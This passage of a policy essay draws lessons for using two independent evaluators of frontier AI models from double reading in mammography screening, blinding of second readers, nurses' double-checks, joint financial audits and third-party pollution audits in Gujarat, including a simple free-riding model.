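Successful early detection also finds small, low-grade tumours, so these figures cannot settle the matter. Estimates of overdiagnosis in screening as a whole vary widely. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an English estimate of 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, or 9.5% before adjusting for differences between women who attend screening and women who do not. An American model in AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* gave 15.4%. AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* describes a Danish analysis that concluded one in three tumours found in women aged 50 to 69 was probably overdiagnosed.

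None of these estimates is specific to the cancers found by second readers, and the share could well be higher among those. If it were half, the Dutch second readers would have found 41 cancers that mattered, at about 15 recalls each rather than 7.5. That is a much worse ratio, though many people would still accept it.

The better reply is that interval cancers fell by 22% with double reading in the European Commission's pooled studies. If double reading only found more harmless tumours, interval cancers would have stayed about the same, because an overdiagnosed cancer never causes symptoms and overlooking one does not usually create an interval cancer. The studies compared groups of women who had not been randomly assigned, so the estimate could be off. The Dutch data add a little support, since nine of the second readers' 61 invasive cancers were of the highest grade, about the same proportion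 as among the first readers' cancers. So second readers do find some dangerous tumours, along with a larger share of mild ones.

AI testing has a rough counterpart to overdiagnosis. A second evaluator might draw out a dangerous capability only with a harness and a computing budget that hardly any attacker could match. The finding would be correct, but it might not justify holding back the model.

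### Replacing one of the radiologists with software

A shortage of radiologists has led several countries to try replacing the second reader with AI. The most important test is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. When its final results appeared in January 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

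As Lång and colleagues describe it, MASAI used software both to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram and to help them read it. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms fell at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. They were told to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In both groups, second readers could see the first reader's assessment.

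Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, collects the results from the trial's three reports. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial set out to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not noticeably change the rate of false alarms.

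Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, also rose in the trial, from 73.8% to 80.5%. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screen or later, and others perhaps never, but detecting any of them raises sensitivity. In the interim results, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ. Sánchez notes that none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

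ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, more directly replaced a radiologist with AI, and applied several reading methods to the same women instead of randomising them. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026. Recalls fell by 4%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, which was also within the study's margin for doing no worse.

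Software can serve as the second reader. It is less clear whether it helps because it makes different mistakes from radiologists or because it reads accurately. The ScreenTrustCAD result for AI alone suggests that much of the benefit could come from accuracy. In MASAI, the software also directed radiologists' attention to the women it scored as highest risk, which a second radiologist does not do.

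There is some evidence that the software and radiologists make different mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the same software gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, which the screening radiologists had not found. It gives that score to only about 10% of all mammograms. This may be partly because its training data included earlier mammograms marked to show cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Later biopsies had revealed these cancers, so the developers could train the software to look for what radiologists miss.

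A second reader who differs from the first helps less if the people settling disagreements tend to miss the same things as the first. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI as the second reader on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, and had 22 human readers arbitrate 8,732 cases. Screening with the AI was no worse than with two human readers. The arbitrators dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers emerged later, between screens or at the next one. If a regulator hired an unusual second evaluator but let conventional ones arbitrate, it could lose some of the second evaluator's findings.

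### What does not carry over to AI testing

In breast screening, both radiologists read the same image, so the second can only correct the first one's interpretation. An AI evaluator partly produces the evidence through elicitation, so a second evaluator with a better harness can find a capability that left no trace in the first one's records. Breast screening may therefore understate what a second AI evaluator could add. But a second evaluator with a worse harness may find less than the first did, and an arbitrator cannot settle that disagreement just by re-examining the two sets of results.

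The ratio of false alarms to real findings in breast screening does not carry over to AI evaluations either, because it depends on how common the condition is. The Dutch second readers raised the share of known cancers found by about 9.5 percentage points and the false alarm rate among women without a known cancer by about 0.5 points. If a second evaluator had the same effect on assessments of 100 AI models, ten of which had a dangerous capability, it would add about one correct finding and half a false alarm. In screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, the second readers added 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer found. The error rates of AI evaluators are unknown, so this example only shows how much the ratio can change with how common the condition is.

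Breast screening also provides far more cases than frontier AI releases do. The gain of 82 detected cancers came from screening 99,013 women, and the readers were highly practised at one narrow task. Each frontier model differs from the last, and evaluators keep changing their tests. Even if two evaluators assessed every new frontier model, estimating the second evaluator's contribution with similar precision would take a long time.

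The hardest difference to get around is that capability evaluations lack a reliable later check on whether the evaluators were right. In breast screening, a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, expose many of the misses within two or three years. If two evaluators both miss a dangerous capability, nothing may happen for years because no attacker tries to use it, or an attack may happen without investigators learning what help the attacker had. The nearest equivalent to an interval cancer is a capability that someone else elicits from the model after its release. To measure what second evaluators add, someone would have to collect such cases across many models, along with what each evaluator had concluded beforehand.

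## What happens when the second examiner knows the first one's answer

Blinding means keeping the second examiner from knowing the first one's finding until both have recorded their own. The second readers in the Dutch series were blinded, but at most English centres they could see the first reader's decision. Many programmes do not use blinding, including four of the five UK services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, note that European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but that the latest version does so only for research studies.

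### How two opinions turn into one

Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram and sees that a colleague has already recalled the woman because of a shadow in the left breast. The radiologist looks at the shadow and asks whether it could be cancer, instead of searching both breasts afresh. Because the answer is usually yes, the radiologist agrees to the recall. The database shows two readers in agreement, and nobody can tell from it that the second reader, working alone, would have cleared the woman. In a programme that arbitrates only disagreements, no third person looks at the case.

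Conversely, if the first reader cleared the woman, the second may look for confirmation that the mammogram is normal and dismiss a faint mark that would otherwise have led to a recall.

The best evidence of this comes from a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In it, 149 specialists who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples each judged 18 biopsies of moles and possible melanomas, then judged the same 18 again at least a year later. The second time, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for a random subset of the biopsies, and it was always either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis.

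Specialists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to raise their own than those who saw none. Those who saw a milder one were 38% more likely to lower theirs. Seeing the other diagnosis also led some of them away from a correct answer. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so asking an evaluator to disregard an earlier finding would probably not work.

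The first examiner's answer seems to influence the second examiner more when the first is more senior. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers start out blinded but can choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. Pairs of readers who agreed more also sent fewer cases to arbitration.

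de Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers it detected. However, they had too few interval cancers to compare what the pairs missed, and they did not know which second readers had looked. A new testing firm working after a well-known government institute might defer to it in the same way.

### Blinding in England

Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not, using data on 1,119,191 women at 43 English breast screening centres. About a third of the women had a blinded second reader, and all the centres arbitrated disagreements. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her an estimated 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader cleared her, the second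 reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time in both conditions. Seeing the first decision therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not with a clearance.

Blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8% for a 60-year-old woman at her first screen (odds ratio 0.923) and by about 13% for a woman of the same age who had attended before (odds ratio 0.871). Cancer detection showed no clear change, at 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without. The share of recalled women who had cancer (the positive predictive value) was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. Sensitivity, with three years of interval cancers included, was almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

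A rough calculation suggests that copying could explain the difference in recalls. At unblinded centres, second readers agreed with an additional 5.6% of the first readers' recalls, or about 3 women per 1,000 screened, and most centres recalled these women without arbitration. The tables in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) imply that arbitrators in England recall about a quarter of the women they review. At that rate, arbitrators would have cleared about 2.3 of these 3 women, which is close to the actual difference in recalls of 2.0 per 1,000.

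The close match may be partly luck, because the centres differed in other ways. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was not, a difference that copying cannot explain because first readers decide first. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their answer, but also that the centres that chose blinding may have had more experienced readers or served different women. They therefore do not claim that blinding caused the improvement. In the six centres that used both methods, the odds ratio was 0.883, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

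### Blinding in the Netherlands

The Dutch comparison had better controls. In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014), Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues studied one screening programme that switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month from July 2009 to July 2011. The study covered 44,491 blinded and 42,996 unblinded screens. The radiologists knew which method they were using, but differences between centres could not explain the result. The programme referred every woman whom either reader flagged.

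The programme referred 3.3% of women with blinding and 2.8% without it. It found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 screens with blinding and 6.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Programme sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without (p = 0.01).

Sensitivity clearly improved with blinding, but the detection rate did not. The detection rate depends partly on how many women have cancer in a given month, while sensitivity is measured only among women who have cancer. Cooper and colleagues report that interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 with blinding. Adding these to the cancers found at screening gives 8.9 known cancers per 1,000 in the blinded months and 8.6 in the others. The two groups therefore had about the same amount of cancer, but blinded readers found more of it at screening. Blinding also led to about five additional recalls for each additional cancer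 found.

### Why blinding raised recalls in one country and lowered them in the other

The combination rule is the obvious explanation. Under the Dutch rule, one reader's flag is enough to recall a woman, so a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, but one who copies a clearance can remove the only flag she would have had. Under arbitration, a second reader who copies a recall adds to the number of recalls, because the woman skips a review that would probably have cleared her.

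If the rule explained the whole difference between the two countries' results, swapping their rules should swap the results. Researchers tried this for the Netherlands by asking a third radiologist to look back at the disagreements in 84,927 of the screens. For England, the recall and disagreement rates in Cooper and colleagues are enough to calculate how many women were flagged by at least one reader.

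| Women recalled | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, either suffices (rule in use) | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Netherlands, disagreements arbitrated (tested afterwards) | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| England, either suffices (calculated) | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| England, disagreements arbitrated (rule in use) | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Arbitration eliminates the Dutch increase. The small remaining difference is in the same direction as the English one, although it could easily be chance. But the Dutch rule does not produce an increase in England, so the combination rule is only part of the explanation.

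In the Netherlands, the two readers disagreed on 19 women per 1,000 when the second didn't know the first's decision, and on only 8 when the second did. Recalls that both readers agreed on rose from 14 to 20 per 1,000 when the second knew the first's decision, so Dutch second readers copied recalls too. But total recalls also fell by about 5 per 1,000, which copying recalls cannot explain. The most likely reason is that second readers hesitated to recall a woman their colleague had cleared.

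Across all the English screens, second readers flagged about 1.7% of women whom the first reader had cleared, with or without blinding. The difference that remains under the Dutch rule comes from the first readers. Perhaps the rule affects how willing readers are to flag a woman, since a flag from one Dutch reader was enough to send her for tests, while a flag from one English reader only led to another opinion. Neither study tested this.

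In the Dutch data, arbitrating every disagreement would have erased the gain in sensitivity from blinding. The sensitivity of blinded reading would have fallen from 83.2% to 76.0%, the same as unblinded reading without arbitration. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tested a milder version in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, arbitrating only when the one reader who flagged the woman had rated the finding as low suspicion. This would have reduced recalls at blinded reading from 3.4% to 2.8% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 81.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

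In the UK study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, arbitration also cut the share of interval cancers marked for recall from 32.4% to 8.8%. Blinding is of limited use if the people who settle disagreements then dismiss most of the findings it preserved.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals try to get an independent second check by requiring two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if each nurse works out the drug and dose separately, and primed if one nurse gives the other some of the answer, for example by saying "this is 5 ml of paracetamol" and asking for confirmation.

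In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check compared what the observers saw with the medical records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and described in detail how to do one. The nurses checked 36 of these doses (1%) independently. They did a primed check for another 3,296, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 231.

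The double-checks made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the gap could still have been due to chance. Each check took more than six minutes of a second nurse's time on average.

Primed checks may still have some value. When policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without, even though almost all of those checks were primed. Nurses may have asked for a second look when they were unsure, which is when it is most likely to help. There were too few independent checks for the researchers to tell whether independence would have reduced errors.

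*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a later randomised trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors. Independent pairs detected 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single nurses. The second check did not significantly improve detection among nurses with less than five years' experience. The trial shows that an independent second check can help, but it did not include primed checks, so it does not show how much of the benefit priming would remove.

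The gain was also smaller than two independent checks would give. Single nurses missed 33.7% of errors, so two nurses who each missed that share independently would together have caught about 89%. Either the nurses tended to miss the same errors or they checked less carefully in pairs than alone.

Interviews and observations in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* help explain why the Sydney nurses did not follow a clear policy. The policy required two signatures, and a primed check was the quickest way to get them when wards were short of staff. Some nurses also saw little point in recalculating a dose they had already given over several shifts. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A law that requires only two evaluators' signatures on a report about an AI model could have the same result, especially if the model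 is a minor update of one that has already passed.

### What two AI evaluators can hide from each other

In AI testing, knowing the first answer can affect both the evidence the second evaluator collects and how it interprets that evidence. An evaluator that has heard that a model cannot break into a company network may stop after 20 attempts and see each failure as confirmation. One that has heard that the model succeeded will probably keep adjusting the harness until the model succeeds again. The second case does less harm, because a sceptic can check the record of a successful run. Hiding negative findings therefore matters most, but positive findings have to be hidden too, because an evaluator that heard only about successes would soon take silence to mean failure.

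Scores, transcripts, draft conclusions and the developer's own test results are fairly easy to withhold. The simplest way is to have both evaluators test at the same time and give their findings to a third body before they talk to each other. If one finds an urgent danger, it can warn the developer and the government without telling the other evaluator. The Massachusetts amendment would require an evaluator to say whether it disagrees with the developer's risk report, but the evaluator could record its own results before opening that report.

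Some sharing between evaluators is useful. If the first evaluator finds that the connection to the model drops after ten minutes, telling the second one saves time and reveals little about the result. Sharing prompts and test tasks is riskier, because any flaws in them would carry over to the second evaluation.

The developer is harder to deal with because it gives both evaluators access to the model and often learns the first result before the second evaluator has finished. Its engineers might then offer the second evaluator less help, or unintentionally hint at what to expect. The developer might also fix a problem that the first evaluator found, so that the second tests a different model and the two findings disagree for a reason neither evaluator knows. Both evaluators therefore need to record exactly which version they tested and which safeguards were active.

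Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can be only partly blinded to earlier results. The developer will usually have published its own test results, and customers may have noticed that the model refuses certain requests. An evaluator that starts work at that stage, as the EU's Code of Practice allows, will probably know what the developer concluded, but it can still avoid seeing another outside evaluator's unpublished findings.

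## When two examiners each do less work

Blinding can keep a second examiner from copying the first one's answer, but both may still do less work because each knows the other exists. Economists call this free-riding, and it can happen even if the examiners never communicate. It may be one reason pairs of nurses in the simulation trial caught fewer errors than two separate checks should have.

### A small model of free-riding

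The numbers in this model are invented to illustrate the argument. An examiner is looking for one fault, such as a dangerous capability that an AI model has, and finds it with probability e. The examiner chooses e by deciding how hard to work. The work costs c·e²/2, so each extra percentage point of probability costs more than the one before. An examiner that misses the fault pays a penalty L, which might be a fine, lost business or a damaged reputation. Let L = 0.6c.

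An examiner working alone chooses the e that makes its expected cost as low as possible:

c·e²/2 + L(1 − e)

As e increases, the cost of the work rises at a rate of c·e and the expected penalty falls at a rate of L. The total is lowest when the two rates are equal, so c·e = L and e = 0.6, which means the examiner finds the fault 60% of the time.

Now add a second, equally good examiner whose misses are unrelated to the first one's. Each pays the full penalty L, but only if both miss the fault. The first examiner's expected cost becomes:

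c·e₁²/2 + L(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

An examiner's work now saves it from the penalty only when the other examiner would have missed the fault, so the first examiner works until c·e₁ = L(1 − e₂). The second faces the same choice, so both settle on the same e, and e = 0.6(1 − e), which gives e = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Both miss the fault with probability 0.625², or 39%, so together they find it 61% of the time, barely more than the 60% for one examiner working alone.

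If the two examiners split the penalty, each examiner's share is only 0.3c when both miss. Then e = 0.3(1 − e), which gives e = 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Both miss with probability 0.77², or 59%, so they find the fault only 41% of the time.

The outcome is much better if each examiner is held responsible for missing the fault, whatever the other finds. Each then faces the same choice as an examiner working alone and picks e = 0.6. Both miss with probability 0.4², or 16%, so together they find the fault 84% of the time.

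| Arrangement | Each finds the fault | Together they find it | Total cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 60% | 60% | 0.18c |
| Two, each pays L if both miss | 37.5% | 61% | 0.14c |
| Two, splitting L if both miss | 23% | 41% | 0.05c |
| Two, each pays L for its own miss | 60% | 84% | 0.36c |

The size of the penalty matters too. If L were 0.3c, a lone examiner would find the fault 30% of the time, and two examiners who were each penalized only when both missed it would find it 41% of the time. If L were 0.9c, the lone examiner would find it 90% of the time and the pair only 72%. In this model, free-riding does the most damage when a lone examiner would work hardest.

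### Large and small audit firms

Economists have modelled the same problem in joint audits, where two firms examine one company and sign a single report. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) compared an audit by one large firm with joint audits by two large firms and by a large firm and a small one. They assumed that a large firm can improve its evidence at a lower marginal cost than a small firm, and that it bears more of the cost, through lawsuits or lost reputation, if the accounts turn out to be wrong. They measured audit quality by the precision of the evidence, meaning how closely it indicates the true figures.

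In the model, two large firms produce the same total precision as one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm's costs rise with the square of the evidence it collects, and that a large firm bearing the whole cost of an error stops at 100 units. If two large firms each bear half of that cost, each has half as much reason to continue and stops at 50, so the total is still 100. Collecting 50 units twice costs half as much as collecting 100 once, which fits the model's prediction that two large firms would charge less than one.

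A large firm paired with a small one produces less precision than the large firm would alone. In the same calculation, suppose the large firm bears 70% of the cost of an error and the small firm 30%, and evidence costs the small firm twice as much. If extra evidence is always worth the same amount, the large firm stops at 70 units and the small firm at 15, for a total of 85. The small firm takes on 30% of the responsibility but replaces only half of the evidence the large firm no longer collects. When Deng and colleagues wrote, the European Commission was considering this kind of pairing as a way to help smaller audit firms grow.

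The model predicts that the mixed pair will also charge less than one large firm if the small firm is nearly as efficient and the large one bears most of the cost of an error. These predictions leave out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge could outweigh the savings. That cost probably does outweigh them, since *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, found no study in which joint audits lowered fees.

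Splitting the penalty did more harm in the first model than in the audit model because the two examiners sometimes found the same fault, which wasted part of their work. In the audit model, the evidence from the two firms adds up. If the two examiners in the first model never both found the fault, each would choose e = 0.3 under a split penalty, and together they would find it 60% of the time, as often as one examiner would. Choosing AI evaluators with different methods may therefore also reduce free-riding.

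Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani concluded from a 2021 model that free-riding is most likely when the two auditors differ in expertise, according to a collection of research published by Mazars (2022), an audit firm that favours joint audits. In the model, quality is high and costs are low when both auditors are similarly expert. If one is much better, giving it more of the work can raise quality and cut costs, but an uneven split can do harm when the two are equally good. Whether two auditors do better than one depends on how much they gain from working together, and if rivalry keeps that gain small, a joint audit can be both worse and more expensive.

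The first model gives a similar result if each examiner loses L only when both miss the fault, and the second examiner's work costs twice as much as the first's. Alone, the better examiner would find the fault 60% of the time and the weaker one 30%. When they are paired, those rates fall to 51% and 15%, and at least one of them finds it 58% of the time, slightly less often than the better examiner would alone. A rule that paired a well-equipped government institute with a new testing firm could have this effect.

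The evidence from real audits is less clear-cut. Marmousez, whose work Mazars also summarises, blamed lower reporting quality at some French companies on two large, similar audit firms relying on each other. *Joint Audits* (2018) found that a more even split of the work was associated with lower quality and higher fees.

### Why a second examiner might make the first work harder

Supporters of joint audits argue that two firms keep each other honest. H3C, the French audit regulator, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that each firm must review the other's work and that this leads the firms to challenge each other. In terms of the model, such a review could make each examiner responsible for what it misses, instead of letting the two share the blame.

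The 84% in the table depends on every miss being discovered, which is unlikely for AI capabilities. Suppose that when both examiners miss a capability, the miss is discovered only one time in four, but when one finds it, the other's miss is always discovered. A lone examiner would then choose e = 0.15. Two examiners who are each penalized for their own misses would settle at e = 0.27, the solution to e = 0.6 × [e + 0.25(1 − e)], and together they would find the capability 47% of the time. If they were each penalized only for joint misses that were discovered, they would find it 24% of the time.

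The risk of exposure by a rival can make both examiners work harder, but only if some misses also come to light in another way. If only the other examiner could expose a miss, the model has just one solution, in which neither examiner works, because an examiner who does no work won't expose the other's misses.

Mutual review also fails if one firm merely signs off on the other's work. H3C therefore inspects how joint auditors divide the hours and fees. It presumes a split no more uneven than 60–40 is balanced, asks for a justification beyond 70–30, and always treats 90–10 as disproportionate. These limits ensure that both firms do a substantial share of the work, but they don't measure how carefully either firm does it.

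Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam proposed joint audits to the UK competition authority as a way to reduce bias and make auditors more sceptical. A single team can become attached to its early judgements, and an outside team could question the assumptions behind them. Marnet and colleagues add that much depends on how the two firms divide the work. A partner at PwC France told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that the second pair of eyes is "somewhat of a myth", because large firms already have their own staff review important decisions. Internal reviewers could supply some of the same scepticism at lower cost, but they have the same employer as their colleagues and usually use the same methods.

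Reputation may limit free-riding as well. If two firms sign the same report and a scandal follows, clients could lose trust in both, so each firm could bear the full damage instead of sharing it. That would put them closer to the 61% in the table than to the 41%. The effect is weaker if the public cannot tell which firm missed the problem, or if clients prefer a firm with a reputation for being lenient.

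Two examiners may also find it easier than one to report a problem that the client wants to hide. H3C argues that a company's managers would find it harder to collude with two firms than with one, and that two firms are in a stronger position to challenge them. Deloitte, one of two firms auditing the airline KLM, agreed about the stronger position, although it saw more drawbacks than advantages in joint audits overall. In Spain, joint auditors who disagree must each state their opinion and reasons in the report, so one firm cannot quietly give way to the other. But the PwC partner warned that a client may "opinion shop" between its two auditors, looking for the more convenient answer.

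Many of these opinions come from interested parties. In France, the largest audit firms mostly oppose joint audits, while the next tier of firms, which gains clients from joint audits, mostly supports them. H3C has no such commercial interest, but it had not measured the effect on audit quality.

### Experiments on auditors and teams

In a more direct test, *Who's Watching?* (Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander, 2019), 47 senior auditors and partners from one of the four largest audit firms judged how reasonable it was to assume that the company in a case could stay in business. Some worked under a joint audit, others expected a review inside their own firm, and the rest expected no review.

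Participants in the joint audit group were the least sceptical, and those who expected an internal review were the most sceptical. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the overall result held when Hoos and colleagues excluded 14 participants who had wrongly answered questions about the set-up. Yet the joint audit group did not seem to put in less effort. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, all three groups considered the same number of facts and took about the same time.

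One explanation is that auditors feel safer accepting the client's view when two firms share the consequences of a wrong judgement. But participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally accountable, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The experiment was also small and measured individual judgements, not what two firms find together. Every participant worked for the kind of firm that generally opposes joint audits.

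Baldauf and Steckel (2012), in *Joint Audit and Accuracy of the Auditor's Report*, reached the opposite conclusion from a case study with 35 auditors in Austria and Germany. Auditors who used a joint approach agreed with one another more often and came closer to the opinion the researchers considered correct. Neither study is large enough to settle the question. They also measured different things, and a joint discussion could correct mistakes even if each auditor starts out less sceptical.

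Laboratory experiments with people who are not auditors can separate the effect of deciding together from the effect of sharing liability. *Compliance in Teams* found that teams of two followed the rules substantially less often than individuals did. Joint liability caused the drop, while deciding together had no effect on the overall rate. In their discussions, team members talked mostly about the risk of an audit catching them. This fits the free-riding model, in which the penalty rule matters more than the number of examiners.

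But making each person's contribution visible does not always help. In *Personal accountability and cooperation in teams*, Sonntag and Zizzo (2018) found that people worked much less when their team could trace output to individuals, and that their effort declined faster over time. This is probably because people who saw colleagues slacking worked less themselves. A regulator could avoid some of this by tracking each evaluator's record without showing it to the other evaluator during testing.

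### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field experiment on independent examiners comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

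The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
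- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy under the old system, the researchers also sent the college teams to some of the other factories near the end of the second year. Auditors there had reported 93% of factories as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

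Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors were not the explanation. The factories also polluted less. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports.

The experiment cannot isolate the second team's effect, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and the possibility of a repeat check, and no factory got repeat checks alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. Auditors could also pocket the higher fee if nobody checked their work.

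The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Under the new system, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The repeat checks may have had their own effect. When the college teams began visiting factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate at those factories, perhaps because they realised that checks could now happen there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they did not randomise the timing of either change.

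The second team in Gujarat also had a different job from a second AI evaluator. It checked a sample of the first auditor's readings, and the regulator did not combine the two sets into a joint finding. Both teams measured the same pollutants at the same places with standard equipment, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. A similar spot check in AI testing could catch invented or careless results, but if it used the first evaluator's harness, it would repeat any elicitation failure.

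## What joint financial audits achieved in France, Denmark and Sweden

In a joint audit, two firms mostly divide the work and then read each other's files, whereas the second team in Gujarat repeated a sample of the first auditor's measurements. France has required joint audits for listed companies since 1966, and Denmark did from 1930 through 2004, so researchers have been able to study the results at real companies.

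### How a joint audit runs

According to H3C's *Joint audit in France* (2022), a guide by the French audit regulator, each firm first studies the company, judges where its accounts are most likely to be wrong, and decides how large an error must be to matter. The two firms then agree on a plan and divide the detailed checks. One might check sales and stock at the French factories while the other checks the foreign subsidiaries.

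Each firm then reviews the other's work (the cross-review) and records in its files why it considers the other's evidence sufficient. The two firms discuss the hardest questions with the company's managers together and sign one report. If they still disagree, the report gives both opinions. An investor who loses money because of a fault the two firms share can claim the full amount from either firm, and that firm can recover the other's part.

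*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a joint audit from a double audit, in which each of two firms does all of the work. In a joint audit, the firms divide the work and review each other's files, so most records are examined in detail by only one firm. If that firm overlooks a false invoice, the other will catch the mistake only if something in the files looks odd.

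### Why Denmark dropped the requirement and France kept it

In both countries, some second auditors signed the report without doing much of the work. Danish law did not specify how the two firms should divide the work. A note adopted in 1995 recommended that both take part in every stage, but set no minimum share for either. Thinggaard and Kiertzner surveyed Danish audits and found that one firm had received more than 80% of the fees in over half of them.

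Danes used the term "lunch auditor" for the extreme case of a joint auditor that attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, which summarises research by Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi, reports that such cases were apparently not widespread, but that people came to associate the term with joint audits in general. After a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish Parliament voted in 2001 to end the joint audit requirement from 2005. In 2005, 68% of listed companies chose a single auditor, and by 2019, 98% did.

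France had similar trouble but responded by tightening the rules. A 1993 report found that at about 20 of the 100 largest French companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession's code of conduct banned the practice that year. In 2007 a new professional standard required the two firms to consult each other, balance the work and review each other's files. H3C later issued its guidelines on splitting hours and fees, and has made joint audits an inspection priority.

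Despite these rules, the French financial markets regulator still found very uneven fees in some audits in 2011. H3C now considers the vast majority of joint audits balanced and effective, though it is judging a system that it oversees.

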